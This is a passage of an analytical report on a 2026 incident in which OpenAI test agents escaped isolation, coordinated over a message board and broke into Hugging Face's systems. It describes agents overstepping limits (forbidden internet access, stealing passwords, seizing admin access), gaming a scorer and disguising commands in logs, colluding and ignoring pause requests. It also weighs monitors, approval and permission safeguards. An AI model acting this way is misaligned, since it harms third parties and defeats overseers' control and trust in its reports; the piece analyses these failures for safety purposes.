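| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and advise that the test does not need to stop. |
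| 4–6 July | Agents overload the service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the message board. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, traces the attack to its own agents and announces this. |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and some internal data. They also took over a third company's application to use as a base, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected.

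METR concludes that the agents' main motive for the attack was to find out how the scoring worked. Within hours, the agents had discovered how to calculate the flag for any task, but they assumed in their written reasoning that a scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that other runs of the test, stored on Hugging Face, would help them fool this scorer. Early reports said instead that the agents were looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they searched Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI still calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the attack.

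METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the flag kept going. If it is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive for the attack. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the family of research models involved and restricted access to their weights. It also promised stricter isolation and wider monitoring. Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used and replaced its passwords. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for full details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports.

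Legal responsibility was less clear. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before anyone knew that it came from a company's test. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear, because the offense requires knowingly hacking a website. No person at OpenAI had chosen the target.

### One model or many agents

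Individual agents were willing to cheat without a group's influence. On 8 May, before there was any message board, a lone agent could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried and failed to get around the block on internet access. Another agent in training had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools did not allow, so it took control of its machine and changed the time. The training program rewarded this, and OpenAI found that similar behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

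The tasks encouraged such behavior too. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR reports an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Sheer numbers also made a breakout more likely. Suppose, purely as an example, that each agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping its isolation. Among 10,000 such agents, the chance that at least one escapes is

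1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

On average ten would escape, and the other 9,990 would still be stuck. With a message board, the first agent to escape can tell all the others how.

This is close to what happened on 10 and 11 July. One agent found working Hugging Face passwords and posted them. The next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in. METR counted 533 agents active on the board in this period, and more than 90% of them took part in the attack.

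The group could also do experiments that a lone agent could not. Some agents deliberately risked wrecking their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One coordinating agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even with a very long run.

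Communication also weakened the agents' restraint. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. This was closest to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, because the agents cooperated when their developer wanted them to work separately.

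Agents in the group got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause, and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. METR doesn't know how much of the coordination helped. The natural baseline would be the same number of agents with the same budget but no way to communicate, but neither company reports such a comparison. METR could not run one either, because OpenAI had already closed off access to the research model.

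The available evidence suggests that the persistence, the cheating and much of the hacking skill came from the model, and that by communicating, agents combined separate discoveries into one large attack. The problem isn't limited to one unusual model, although OpenAI calls the incident an outlier. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in, and on 19 July agents running on a different internal model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

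### What the readable text was worth

After the attack, METR read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and could often follow why an agent joined the attack even though it recognized that this was outside its task. At least 20% of these agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. They were open about this in their reasoning and showed no interest in hiding the reasoning itself. This supports Shinn and colleagues' suggestion that written thoughts can reveal an agent's intentions.

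But nobody read the text in time. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and at 250 words a minute a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. Three investigators had six days on site and used GPT-5.6 Sol agents for most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

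Automatic monitoring can be faster. OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses on models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is a strong point in favor of agents with readable reasoning, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. A monitor may do worse on a new kind of misbehavior.

The incident is harder to reconcile with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument about goals. ExploitGym's plain-language instructions required the agent to use the intended weakness. The agents understood this rule well enough to discuss it at length, but they put enormous effort into getting around it. Evidently, a goal written as a sentence doesn't override what a model has learned to do through rewards.

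We also can't assume that the reasoning will stay readable. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the monitorability of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had decreased. Readable reasoning is an advantage of today's agents, but developers have to measure it in each new model.

### Ordinary safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is to ask a person to approve each action, as AutoGPT did unless the user switched to continuous mode. This works for one agent taking a few steps. The agents on the message board posted about ten messages or files a minute, day and night. Checking each one for ten seconds would have taken a person more than 190 hours, not counting the agents' other actions. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests also tend to stop reading them carefully.

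Developers can require approval only for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. But they then have to decide in advance which actions are dangerous, and some dangerous actions look routine. For example, the OpenAI agents built their message board through a service they were supposed to use.

Another model can review the actions instead. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's automatic reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked from the incident. But when dangerous actions are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If agents take 100,000 actions and 20 are dangerous, a reviewer that catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would raise 18 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If each alarm stops the work until a person responds, the agents lose much of their speed. The reviewer may also miss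 the same dangers as the agents, especially if it comes from the same family of models.

Narrow permissions limit the damage even when a reviewer misses something. An agent that only summarizes reports does not need permission to delete them. Before the attack, many of OpenAI's agents shared one set of login details for the software service, and the company has since restricted their access. Narrow permissions also prevent an agent from doing legitimate work that requires access it lacks. Restrictions can hinder defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, the guardrails on commercial models could not distinguish its staff from attackers, so the company ran an open model on its own computers.

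A spending limit caps the cost of an agent stuck in a loop. It may also improve safety, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more reasoning tokens. However, a low limit also stops agents from solving hard problems, and limits on each agent don't contain a group. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and the newer agent then directed hundreds of others.

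It would help not to penalize agents for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI says one cause of the incident was hard tasks that agents had no safe way to give up on. The reward for giving up has to be small enough that agents don't abandon difficult tasks they could solve.

People can use logs to work out what happened, as long as the agents can't change them. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. These cases were small tests, but more skillful tampering would be harder to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Logs are also useless if nobody acts on them, and OpenAI had a relevant alert two weeks before the attack.

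Finally, developers can test the whole system, including its scaffold, permissions and other agents, as well as the model itself. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the harness and instructions from its products. The result is preliminary, and it comes from the company that sells the products. It suggests that testing only the model can overstate a product's danger, though such a test can also understate the danger of the same model in a more powerful scaffold.

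Testing whole systems takes a lot of work because there are so many of them. Five models, four sets of tools, three levels of permission and four team sizes make 240 combinations, and each needs repeated runs to reveal rare failures. The tests can also cause harm, as OpenAI's did. A realistic test gives agents working accounts and internet access, but a safe test has to use simulated copies, which take time to build and may leave out the shared service that real agents would exploit.
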